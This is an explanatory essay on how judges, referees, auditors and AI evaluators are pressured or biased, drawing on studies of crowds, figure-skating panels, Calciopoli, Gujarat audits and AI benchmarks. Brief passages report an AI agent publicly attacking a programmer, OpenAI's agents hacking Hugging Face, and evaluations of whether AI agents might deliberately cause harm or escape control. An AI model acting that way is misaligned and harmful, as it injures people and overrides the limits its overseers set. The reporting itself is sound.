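Many leagues stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and finished their seasons a few months later behind closed doors, with largely the same teams and referees. Researchers could therefore compare matches with and without spectators in a single season.

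*Causal Effects of an Absent Crowd on Performances and Refereeing Decisions During Covid-19* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) compared matches with and without crowds in 23 leagues across 17 countries. Without a crowd, referees showed away teams about one fewer yellow card every three matches. *How Does Spectator Presence Affect Football?* (Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) used more than 40,000 matches, over 1,000 of them in empty stadiums. Referees normally gave away teams more fouls, yellow cards and red cards than home teams, but this difference disappeared in empty stadiums.

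Home teams still won more often than away teams, and Wunderlich and colleagues found no clear fall in that advantage. *Social Pressure in the Stadiums* (Scoppa, 2021) found that home advantage fell by almost half in the top two divisions of five countries. Both studies nevertheless found that referees treated the two sides more evenly.

Players also behave differently in an empty stadium. An away team that nobody is jeering may commit fewer fouls and deserve fewer cards. The matches were also played in summer, with extra substitutes allowed. An older experiment kept the players' behaviour constant by showing every referee the same video. In *The Influence of Crowd Noise and Experience upon Refereeing Decisions in Football*, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) asked 40 qualified referees to judge 47 challenges from an English match. Some referees heard the crowd and others watched in silence.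 Those who heard the noise called 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team.

The referees in that experiment had no reason to be afraid. They may have treated the crowd's reaction as a clue, since 40,000 people shouting about a tackle might have noticed something. But a home crowd shouts about fouls against its own players and not about fouls by them, so an honest referee who relies on the noise will favor the home team without feeling any pressure. Forty messages about one missile report could affect an editor in the same way, even if all of them are polite.

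### What could protect the judge

Removing the crowd is the protection with the best evidence, because researchers have compared referees' decisions with and without one. Football can't do without spectators for long, but other judges often don't need to hear from the public while they decide. A newspaper could have an editor read correction requests and pass only new evidence to the reporter, without saying how many people had complained.

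The evidence for *police action and bans* is much weaker. Punishment should deter people who expect it, but the cases of Frisk and Meler can't show how many threats it prevents. It probably works best on someone like Koca, who had a reputation, a position and a club to lose. A gambler who uses a false name has less to fear. Haim sent more messages after Fabian went to the police. If Polymarket closes a trader's account, the trader may be able to open another with a new cryptocurrency wallet. Bans would work better if the platform also froze the winnings, since that would remove the reason for the threat.

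*Keeping contact details private* makes threats harder to deliver. After the Swiss referee Urs Meier disallowed a late England goal at the 2004 European Championship, British tabloids published his details. He received death threats and thousands of abusive emails, and needed police protection. Haim boasted that he had needed less than five minutes to find out where Fabian lived. Shambaugh, the programmer an AI agent publicly attacked, believed it helped to have removed personal information from the internet beforehand. These are individual cases, and nobody has compared similar judges with and without such privacy. But keeping an address private takes little effort, and a judge who does so can still sign the verdict.

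Hiding the judge's identity altogether goes further, but it suits some jobs better than others. People who rate chatbot answers can easily stay anonymous, but Fabian can't, because readers' trust in a report depends partly on knowing who wrote it. Anonymity also wouldn't have helped with the map, since whoever edited it presumably knew about the bet without anyone having to find them.

#### More than one source

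A bet that draws on several sources should be harder to corrupt if the sources are independent. Suppose that each of three reporters has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure. If the bet follows the majority, the gamblers need two of them, and their chance of success falls from 20% to about 10%. If two of the reporters only repeat what the first one wrote, their chance stays at 20%. Other outlets were repeating Fabian's report. Daniel complained to him that The Economist was already quoting him, though it was actually The Economic Times, an Indian news site.

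The rule for handling disagreement between sources also matters. If "yes" requires all three reporters to agree, gamblers who want "no" need to sway only one of them, and their chance of success rises to about 49%. Polymarket's rules may have this weakness. CryptoRank's *Iran military action against Israel on* (2026) gives the terms of a similar bet that opened a week after the Beit Shemesh missile. The bet relied on official statements or "a consensus of credible reporting", and "no" won if there was no consensus on when a strike took place by the end of the third day after it. How safe this rule is depends on whether one dissenting report can break a consensus.

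The rules for the Myrnohrad bet named a second map, made by the Ukrainian project DeepState, but only as a replacement if the first became unavailable. If the rules had required both maps to show the junction in Russian hands, one false edit would not have been enough to settle the bet. But the people who make these maps may not want them used this way. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that DeepState objected to the use of its data, and that by mid-November 2025 Polymarket had nearly 100 active bets on the war, with almost 100 million dollars at stake.

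The Institute for the Study of War objected too. Its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) now forbids anyone to rely on its maps for "markets and speculative markets". It isn't clear how the institute could enforce this against a platform that only tells its users to look at a public map. Its other change, adding a note to the map while staff are editing it and a second note once the day's changes are final, looks more useful. If bets were settled only on the final version, the editor's colleagues would have some time to catch a false edit, without extra trouble for anyone.

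#### Refusing the bet

A platform can also decline to offer bets that depend on one person's report. This removes the motive to threaten that person, so it should protect even people whom the police and the platform would never have known to protect. However, nobody has tested what happens to threats when such bets disappear.

Polymarket has shown that it can refuse a bet. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* that it took down a bet about American pilots shot down over Iran and said the bet should never have appeared. But it was still listing other bets on war when Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal demands answers from Polymarket following suspicious bets on ceasefire* (2026), called its new rules "paltry, inadequate, and late".

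In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, proposed criteria for deciding which bets are against the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that bets on war would be "highly likely" to fail these criteria, and that bets on refereeing decisions would be likely to fail them. Unclear settlement rules or a particular risk of manipulation would also count against a bet. ESPN Today's *No injuries, no props* quotes a passage that disfavours bets on events where knowledge is concentrated "in a single individual". The CFTC was concerned about insider trading, but when only one person knows the answer, everyone else usually has to take that person's word for it. A rule against such bets would therefore protect judges as well as gamblers.

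The proposal is less strict than it sounds. The existing rule, read literally, bans all bets on war from registered exchanges, whereas the new one would have the CFTC consider them case by case. Barring bets on individual refereeing decisions would still leave bets on the match result, which a referee can influence just as well. The rule would cover only exchanges registered in the United States, while most of Polymarket's trading takes place on its offshore platform. The CFTC would have to weigh whether refusing a bet at home would send more gamblers offshore.

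## Judging panels: vote trading, secret scores and ways of combining marks

A contest organizer can appoint several judges and combine their marks. This reduces honest error, because one judge's generous mark tends to offset another's harsh one. If nine judges make independent errors of about the same size, the typical error in their average is a third of a single judge's. A panel also makes a bribe less useful, because someone who bribes one judge out of nine still has eight honest marks to overcome.

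Both benefits depend on the judges being independent. If all nine prefer the same style of skating, averaging doesn't correct that preference, and if they answer to the same boss, one threat may reach them all. Panels also make vote trading possible, because a judge can trade a mark they care little about for one they care about a lot.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The *mean* is the average of all the marks. A *trimmed mean* is the average after dropping the highest and lowest marks, and the *median* is the middle mark when all the marks are put in order. Suppose nine judges would honestly give a skater 7.0, but someone has gained control of a few of them, and those judges give 9.0.

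| Captured judges | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.22 | 7.00 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.67 | 7.57 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 8.11 | 8.14 | 9.0 |

Trimming completely removes one false mark. It helps much less against three, because it drops only one of them, and with five captured judges it is slightly worse than the plain mean. The median doesn't move until the captured judges are a majority, so someone trying to fix a result gains nothing from capturing only four. Five captured judges control the median completely, so if they all gave 10.0, it would be 10.0.

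Real judges never agree as closely as those in the table, so trimming is less useful than the table suggests. Suppose the honest marks run from 6.6 to 7.4 in steps of 0.1, so that all three methods give 7.0. If the judge who honestly favours 7.0 gives 9.0 instead, the mean rises by 0.22 and the trimmed mean by only 0.06. If the same judge gives 7.3, the mean rises by 0.03 and the trimmed mean by 0.04. Trimming drops the top mark whoever gave it, so a modest exaggeration that stays below the top counts in full. The median rises to 7.1 in both cases.

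Figure skating now uses a trimmed mean, and most favouritism in the sport is modest. *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) models a nine-judge panel in which one judge adds a bonus for a skater from their own country. When the bonus is of typical size, about 97% of its effect on the average remains after trimming. When it is larger than the bonus given by 95% of judges, 87.5% remains.

### The 1998 and 2002 Olympics

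Before 2002, skating used a form of majority rule. Each judge marked technical merit and artistic impression from 0.0 to 6.0, and the totals determined that judge's ranking of the skaters. If five of nine judges ranked a skater first, that skater won, even if the other four ranked them last (Zitzewitz 2012, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*).

At the 1998 Winter Olympics, a judge taped the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov saying how he planned to rank the contestants before they had skated. The tape is unusually direct evidence, because a ranking chosen before anyone skates can't depend on how they skate. But the tape alone doesn't show what Balkov stood to get in return.

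The larger scandal came at the 2002 Games in Salt Lake City. Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze of Russia won the pairs event, although most observers thought that Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada had skated better. The judges from China, France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine ranked the Russians first, allegedly by prior agreement, and the other four judges ranked the Canadians first. With a five-to-four split, a single judge could have reversed the result.

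Suspicion centred on the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne. After the event she indicated that her national federation had pressured her to vote for the Russian pair in exchange for a Russian vote for a French couple in ice dance. She later recanted. Other reports alleged pressure from the Russian mafia, and by the end of July police had arrested a man on charges of fixing the event.

The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, and the International Olympic Committee investigated. According to Newsday (2026), Le Gougne was found guilty of misconduct and suspended, and the Canadians received gold medals while the Russians kept theirs. The Comeback reports that Didier Gailhaguet, the head of the French federation, was also suspended. The misconduct finding is better established than the account of the vote trade, which rests largely on a statement that Le Gougne withdrew.

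Some statistical evidence supports the existence of blocs. In earlier work on the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons, Zitzewitz tried every way of dividing the ten leading countries into two groups, with some left unaffiliated. The division that best fitted the judges' marks had France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in one bloc and Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in the other. He had left out the disputed pairs event, so that event couldn't have produced the pattern. But the pattern could also arise without any agreement between judges, because those from countries with similar skating traditions may share tastes.

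### What the skating union changed

The ISU introduced most of its reforms in two stages, starting with *secret scores* in the 2002–03 season. It still published the marks but no longer disclosed which judge had given each one. It hoped to protect judges from outside pressure, since a federation can't punish a judge for a mark it can't trace to them. Secrecy would also let a judge who had promised a vote break the promise without anyone noticing.

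The ISU also began *dropping some judges' marks at random*, so that conspirators would need a larger group to be sure of the result. In one version, 12 judges gave marks but only nine counted. If a majority of those nine decided the result, a group of five would control it only when all five of their marks counted, which would happen 16% of the time. A group would need eight members to be certain.

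Choosing at random which judges' marks count can also change an honest result. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted. Skating had adopted the trimmed mean by then. Under any kind of average, dropping marks at random makes the influence of a group of judges less predictable but not much smaller.

Larger panels reduced each judge's weight. The International Skating Union went from nine judges to 14 at major championships, then to 12, and in 2008–09 back to nine to save money. But a larger panel also has room for judges from more countries, and the share of performances with a judge from the skater's own country rose from 53% to 69%.

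In the second stage, the ISU introduced *points for set elements*, at some events in 2003–04 and at the rest a season later. Each jump, spin or step sequence has a base value fixed in advance, and a separate technical panel checks what the skater did. The judges grade how well the skater performed each element, originally from −3 to +3, and mark broader qualities such as choreography. The ISU wanted to leave less to the judges' discretion, and about half of the variation in total scores came to depend on things the individual judges didn't decide.

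At the same time, the ISU replaced median rankings with the trimmed mean. A bare majority of judges could no longer completely control the result, but a judge could now help a skater more by scoring that skater further ahead of rivals.

### Testing secret scores

Zitzewitz set out to test whether secrecy had reduced favouritism and vote trading. The difficulty was that secrecy also hid the evidence, because nobody could compare a judge's marks for a compatriot with the rest of the panel's. He measured the *compatriot-judge effect* instead, which is the total advantage a competitor gains from having a judge of the same country on the panel. It requires only the panel's combined score and a list of the countries on the panel:

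score = b × (1 with a compatriot judge, 0 without) + skater's usual level + generosity of the round + chance

The method estimates the effect, b, by comparing a skater's scores when a compatriot is on the panel to the same skater's scores when none is, after allowing for how generous each panel was. It also allows for skaters doing better in or near their home country.

Even when marks are public, a total like this includes points added by the other judges, which a comparison within the panel misses. Zitzewitz had estimated that, in the seasons before the scandal, a skater's compatriot on the panel raised their mark about three times as much as each of the other judges did. If the compatriot adds three points and eight colleagues add one each, the compatriot seems only two points too generous compared with the others. Yet the skater has gained 11 points across the panel, including eight from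 the other judges that could come from vote trading.

He compared three samples of events. The last column shows the effect divided by the typical spread of scores between skaters in a round, because the points system uses a different scale.

| Sample | Events | Performances | Judges per performance | Effect in points | Effect relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named scores, old marks (2000–02) | 16 | 2,976 | 8.4 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
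| Secret scores, old marks (2002–04) | 23 | 3,678 | 11.1 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Secret scores, points system (2003–09) | 107 | 15,159 | 10.2 | 0.612 | 0.051 |

After scores became secret, the effect rose by about 20%, from 0.053 to 0.064 points, but the rise was not statistically significant. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.043 and 0.035, so the 95% interval for the change is roughly −0.10 to +0.12 points. Secrecy could therefore have eliminated the effect or tripled it. All of the measured rise was in technical merit, while the effect on artistic marks stayed at 0.033.

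Zitzewitz argues that the effect of having a compatriot on the panel should have fallen even without secrecy, because one judge's mark counts for less on a larger panel. His conclusion that there is little evidence that secrecy worked is fair. The claim in Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* that the reforms had increased favouritism went too far.

The estimate for the points system is much more precise and clearly above zero. Relative to the spread of scores, the effect was about as large as before, although judges now controlled a smaller part of the total.

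Zitzewitz found that skaters with a compatriot judge had an advantage only in the marks that depended on judges' opinions. At those events, their programmes had no higher base values and they received no fewer deductions for obvious faults. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that skaters perform better when they have a compatriot judge, perhaps because federations send judges when they expect to do well. However, he could not tell which opinions were right, and a compatriot may sometimes offset a bias against the skater.

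He also looked for the kind of exchange alleged in 2002, in which a judge in one discipline helps a skater in return for a vote in another. Skaters got slightly higher marks when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same event. The gain was 0.09 points for each such discipline, compared with 0.39 for a compatriot on their own panel. This indirect evidence suggests that secrecy had not ended vote trading.

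### The argument over secrecy

The argument for secret scores is that they make corrupt bargains hard to enforce. Suppose two judges agree to help each other's skaters. Each values the help at 10 and counts giving a false mark as a loss of 3, so each gains 7 if both keep their word. A judge who accepts the help but marks honestly gains 10. If scores are public, the partner can see the betrayal and refuse to deal again, but if they are secret, the partner may see only a disappointing total that any of several judges could have caused. Judges who expect to be cheated have little reason to make the bargain.

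This protection works only if judges can't prove how they voted. For several years the ISU kept each unnamed judge's marks in the same column of the score sheet, so a judge could in principle have proved which column was theirs by giving an unimportant skater an odd combination of marks. The ISU began shuffling the columns in 2010. Secrecy also fails when the panel is unanimous, because everyone then knows how each judge voted.

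The case against secrecy is that it also hides bias from outsiders. Sonia Bianchetti, a former judge and ISU official, led a successful effort in the 1970s to have all Soviet judges suspended for a season over repeated national bias. She told BuzzFeed News that anonymous judging was the worst mistake the ISU ever made (*Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries*). The American federation kept publishing each judge's marks at its own national competitions.

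The ISU had promised to monitor judges itself. Its method, which BuzzFeed News reconstructed from public documents, was to flag marks outside a "corridor" around the panel's average. The corridor was so wide that the method would have flagged barely 1% of marks for technical elements and even fewer for artistic components. The method also examined one performance at a time, so a judge could add a little to every compatriot's score for years without being flagged. Zitzewitz argues more generally that an organization can go easy on its own judges when only it has access to the data. If the data are public, anyone can check them and correct other people's mistakes.

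Publishing each judge's marks has a weakness too, because critics usually identify a biased judge by comparing their marks with the rest of the panel's. One judge told BuzzFeed News that five or six members of a panel had sometimes agreed on their marks in advance, which made an honest colleague look biased. To detect this, a reviewer would need to compare the marks with something else, such as a fresh assessment from video by people who weren't on the panel.

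Zitzewitz proposed publishing the named marks as a single, easily analysed dataset. This would greatly help outsiders but be of little use to conspirators, who already know which few marks to look up.

### Named scores since 2016

In 2014 the ISU's member federations rejected a proposal to end judges' anonymity, according to Fox Sports' *ISU rejects proposals to amend age limits* (2014). Two years later they voted almost unanimously to end it, and judges' names appeared beside their scores again from the 2016–17 season. The ISU said the change made it possible to trace both bias and the quality of judging.

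BuzzFeed News analysed the data from more than 1,600 performances up to December 2017 and found that judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points more than the rest of the panel did. For 27 of more than 200 judges, the pattern was so consistent that chance alone would produce it less than once in 100,000 times. Sixteen of those 27 were about to work at the 2018 Winter Olympics. The ISU later suspended two Chinese judges for favouring Chinese skaters at those Games.

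Liu and Shen tracked the bias over ten seasons, using marks from 620 judges at 172 competitions. They measured how much extra each judge gave compatriots, as a percentage of roughly the best score of the season. This extra averaged 2.43% in the first two seasons, 1.92% in the next two full seasons and 1.44% from 2021–22 onwards.

The bias was highest in the first two seasons of named scores, so publication alone doesn't seem to have been enough. It first fell after the ISU suspended the Chinese judges and began requiring its reviewers to report suspected national bias at every competition. It fell again around the time the ISU suspended another judge and told reviewers to compare a judge's total for each skater with the same judge's totals for the skaters placed just above and below.

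This timing suggests that bias fell when somebody acted on the marks, but it doesn't prove it, because the ISU changed the grading scale just before the first drop and there is no similar group of judges without the new checks to compare with. The figures also can't show how biased judges were during the years of secrecy, because we still don't know which judge gave which mark.

#### Favouritism or taste

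A judge who favors compatriots may just like a familiar style of skating. Liu and Shen tested this explanation with competitions in which a random draw set the starting order. Judges gave compatriots a bonus of 1.99% if they skated first and 1.29% if they skated last. Taste shouldn't vary with a random starting order, but a judge who wants to improve a compatriot's placing knows less about how large a bonus is needed when most of the field has yet to skate, and so may give a larger one. Liu and Shen conclude that at least a fifth of the average bonus comes from something other than taste and familiarity.

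Judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals. In the second part of a competition, they took about 0.26% off the marks of a rival who skated after the compatriot, but only if the compatriot was still in contention. One judge's penalty is small, but a skater may face several judges with a reason to impose it. With three or four such judges, the combined penalty averages 36–48% of the bonus from one compatriot judge.

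Liu and Shen found weaker evidence of vote trading than Zitzewitz did. At first, they also found that judges gave higher total scores to skaters from another panel member's country. But when they controlled for factors such as a skater's earlier results and choreographer, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. A smaller effect remained in the marks for artistic and general quality, which could just as easily reflect courtesy to a colleague as a deal. Vote trading may have declined, or the older estimates may have been too high because they lacked these controls.

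### The ice dance result at the 2026 Winter Olympics

In February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the Olympic ice dance title by 1.43 points over Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States (Michigan Public, 2026). In the free dance, the second of the competition's two parts, the French judge's marks put the French couple 7.71 points ahead. Five of the other eight judges scored the Americans higher. According to Newsday, the Americans would have won gold if the French judge's marks had not counted.

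The ISU replied that a range of scores is normal and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". The American federation did not appeal within the 24 hours allowed. A large gap between one judge and the others is weak evidence of intent, and nobody has shown there was a deal.

The method of combining marks probably mattered. Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans in the free dance, so the majority rule used before 2002 would have put them ahead of the French there, assuming each judge would have ranked the two couples in the same order under that rule. Under the trimmed mean, one judge's strong preference could outweigh a majority on the other side. Liu and Shen estimate that 86–96% of the effect of the French judge's unusual marks for the two couples would remain after trimming.

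The draw for the panels also mattered, because it put the French judge on the panel for both parts but the American judge only on the free dance panel. Over the previous ten seasons, American ice dance judges had favoured their compatriots at major championships even more than French judges had, so an American judge in the first part would probably have helped Chock and Bates.

Thirteen judges were available, which allowed 90,090 combinations of panels for the two parts. Liu and Shen first simulated these draws with judges who had no national bias and disagreed only by chance. The French couple lost the title in about 34% of the draws. The researchers then used real marks for the judges who had sat on the panels, and estimated marks with typical national biases added for those who had not. The couple lost the title in 45–57% of these draws, depending on how the researchers modelled chance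 disagreement. In the men's and pairs events, where the winners led by more than ten points, no draw changed the champion.

The simulation can't show who deserved to win, because it has no measure of skating quality apart from the judges' marks. But it suggests that in a close contest, the choice of panel can matter about as much as the difference between the skaters. Liu and Shen recommend keeping judges from the leading skaters' countries off the panel where possible, and otherwise including all of them.

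In October 2026, Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) reported that the ISU would discuss letting skaters challenge judges' marks. An appeal could correct one judge's extreme mark, but it would be much less effective against a majority of judges who had agreed on the result, unless the people hearing the appeal judged the performance afresh instead of comparing each mark with the panel's average.

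## Who appoints, pays and informs the judge

The judges for the 2026 Olympic ice dance were drawn at random. In many other settings an official chooses them, and someone who can influence that official may benefit from dozens of verdicts without asking any judge for a false verdict. Paying the judges, or deciding what evidence they see, gives similar power. Each verdict may be honest, so a video review may find nothing wrong.

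### Choosing referees in Italy

In May 2006 Italian newspapers published transcripts of tapped phone calls between Luciano Moggi, general manager of the football club Juventus, and Paolo Bergamo and Pierluigi Pairetto, the two officials who assigned referees in the top division. The scandal became known as Calciopoli. In the 2004–05 season, when many of the calls took place, Bergamo and Pairetto sorted matches and referees into groups, and a draw then matched referees to games within each group. Moggi and Bergamo discussed which referees should go in which group.

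Influence over the groups could matter even if the draw was fair and nobody had spoken to a referee. If a group contains four referees and a club likes two of them, the club has a 50% chance of getting one it likes. Replacing one of the others with a third referee it likes raises the chance to 75%.

Sports tribunals took two league titles from Juventus, relegated it and deducted points from several other clubs. They reasoned that a club could gain an unfair advantage in the league table through its hold over the people who appoint referees, without altering any single result. They did not establish that anyone had fixed a particular Juventus match. Moggi got a five-year ban, which the federation later extended to life. A criminal court in Naples convicted him of conspiracy in 2011, but Italy's highest court ended that case in 2015 because the time limit had expired.

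Moggi denied wrongdoing, and his defence presented evidence of calls in which officials of other clubs, including Inter Milan, had also lobbied the two men. In 2011 the federation's prosecutor concluded that Inter's calls had also broken the rules, but that too much time had passed for any punishment.

The Italian federation had already replaced Bergamo and Pairetto in 2005 and abolished the draw, leaving a single official to pick the referees. After the scandal an outside commissioner, Guido Rossi, ran the federation for some months and put Francesco Saverio Borrelli, a former chief prosecutor of Milan, in charge of its investigations. In 2007 Pierluigi Collina, the most famous referee of his generation, took over the appointments. These changes brought in people the public trusted more, but one person still decided who refereed each match.

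#### The Rocchi investigation

In April 2026 Milan prosecutors placed a later holder of that job, Gianluca Rocchi, under criminal investigation. Associated Press (2026) reported two main allegations about the 2024–25 season. One was that he had replaced the official for an Inter match with someone Inter preferred. The other was that he had banged on the window of the video officials' booth during a match between Udinese and Parma and recommended that they call for a penalty review. Rocchi stepped down. His lawyer said he had knocked to correct a serious mistake, not to alter the result.

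In July the prosecutors moved to drop the case about appointments. According to Il Foglio's *The Milan Public Prosecutor's Office has requested that the investigation into Inter* (2026), they had established individual instances of alleged interference through wiretaps, questioning and surveillance. But they found no "structured system aimed at interfering with appointments", and sports fraud requires fraudulent conduct that could affect the integrity of a particular match. They sent the material on the video booth to prosecutors in Monza, where the booth is, and copies of the files to the sports authorities for possible disciplinary action.

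Press accounts differ on some details. Associated Press wrote that the prosecutor had dismissed the case, but Il Foglio wrote that a judge had been asked to dismiss it. Associated Press reported that Inter was not implicated, while Il Foglio wrote that prosecutors had registered the club as a suspect and immediately closed its case.

Rocchi may have done nothing wrong, and the outcome is not evidence that he did. But the case shows how hard this kind of influence would be to prove. The person who appoints referees often changes appointments for ordinary reasons, such as illness, form or a referee's history with a club. To prove corruption, a prosecutor has to show why that person made a particular change, then connect it to a match in which the referee may have made every call honestly.

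Match results are little help in detecting whether a club benefits from having referees it likes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strong club gains an average of 0.1 points in each match with such a referee. Over a full season of 38 such matches, it would gain 3.8 points. Luck alone typically moves a strong club's total by about 7 points in either direction, so nobody could detect the advantage from one season's results. An advantage of that size could still decide a title, since a single point separated the top two clubs in 2024–25.

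Sports bodies have an easier task than criminal prosecutors because they can punish the contact itself. The tribunals in 2006 didn't need to prove that a match was fixed to act against Moggi. A sports body can use telephone records to enforce a rule against clubs discussing referee appointments with the person who makes them, and it doesn't have to work out what a different referee would have done.

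### Judges chosen centrally or by national federations

A national federation that wants its athletes to win can send judges who already favour them, without having to give those judges any instructions. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) summarizes Zitzewitz's 2006 research on how judges were chosen for the Olympics. Ski jumping's international federation chose its judges centrally and picked the less nationalistic ones, while in figure skating the national federations chose and picked the more nationalistic ones.

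Judges had reason to adapt to whoever controlled their careers. Ski jumping judges were less biased in minor competitions than in major ones, apparently because a biased record could keep them from being chosen to judge at the Olympics. Skating judges were more biased in minor competitions, and Zitzewitz suggests that pressure from their federations may have made them more biased than they wanted to be.

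A ski jumper with a compatriot on the panel got a higher mark from that judge, but the other four judges marked the jumper slightly lower, which cancelled the advantage. On skating panels, the other judges' marks added to the advantage.

This comparison covers only two sports, and they differ in more than who appoints the judges. Much of a ski jumper's score comes from the measured length of the jump, so a judge has less to gain by cheating. Zitzewitz also thinks that culture matters and is harder to fix than incentives. The evidence on selection is stronger than the evidence on behaviour because it comes from comparing judges within the same sport to see which of them went to the Olympics.

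Even central appointment has a weakness. If judges behave well in minor contests to reach the Olympics, their records make them look more neutral than they will be once they get there. An AI evaluator who hopes for an invitation from a developer instead has a reason to write mild reports, since the developer may prefer someone who has written them before.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying judges comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

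Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, they made several changes together:

- the regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, higher than plants usually paid
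- a separate technical team repeated some of the auditor's measurements, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the dust and soot in the smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, which suggests that they knew what number the client needed and sometimes measured nothing.

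The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly on the plants the regulator had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at plants that had been polluting heavily. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the state's audits.

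The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. With random assignment but no repeat checks, auditors might have had no reason to lie but also no reason to visit the plant. The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, since accurate reports alone might have changed nothing.

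#### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers generally choose who evaluates their models, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. But an AI evaluation is harder to check by repeating it. Two competent teams who measure the same chimney's emissions should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that something is wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest teams could therefore disagree widely, and a different result from a second team would not show that the first had been careless or too friendly to the developer.

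Repeat checks are more promising for narrower claims, because a second team can rerun a test of hacking ability or reread a sample of transcripts. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, and there are few for the most advanced models. Paying from a central fund has neither problem, since it only requires someone other than the developer to hand out the money.

### Funding the test and choosing the result

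A company that pays for a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can gain an advantage without changing the scores. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

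OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the company's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back from the company as a check.

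Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December. It also used less computing power to answer, and Epoch used a different selection of problems. Even if OpenAI's December score was fair, the secrecy was harmful because readers at the time could not tell how much to trust it. A contributor who knew that a developer owned the benchmark might also have refused to write problems for it.

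#### The best of 27 scores

A company can also influence a ranking by having its models judged many times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model there under false names and disclose only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

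This raises scores even if every version is equally good and every vote is honest. Each score contains some luck, and the version with the highest score is likely to be one of the luckiest. If the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the published score will exceed the model's true quality by these amounts on average:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
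|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Versions that aren't identical also differ in quality, so a company that tests many has a legitimate reason to release the best one. But its rivals' published scores may come from a single attempt.

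The companies that entered the most models also got the most data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's votes and conversations, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. A developer can train on that data to please the site's visitors in particular.

The site's operators disputed parts of the study, arguing that any developer could submit several models and that a released model keeps collecting new votes, so the effect of a lucky start fades. That is a good answer to the arithmetic in the table if the site ranks the same model it tested. But Meta's high-ranking version of Llama 4 was an experimental model tuned for conversation, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked far lower. The operators apologized for not making this clearer and changed their rules.

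A developer that commissions five honest reports and publishes only the most favorable one gains as much as a company that tests five versions and publishes only the best result. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reports the developer commissioned.

### What evaluators may see and publish

METR has published the terms of several assessments of AI developers, which show how much control the companies kept. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered to let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would deliberately cause harm. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public version, according to METR's explanation, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

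In August METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read the transcripts alone in six days, each of the three would have had to get through about 72 a day.

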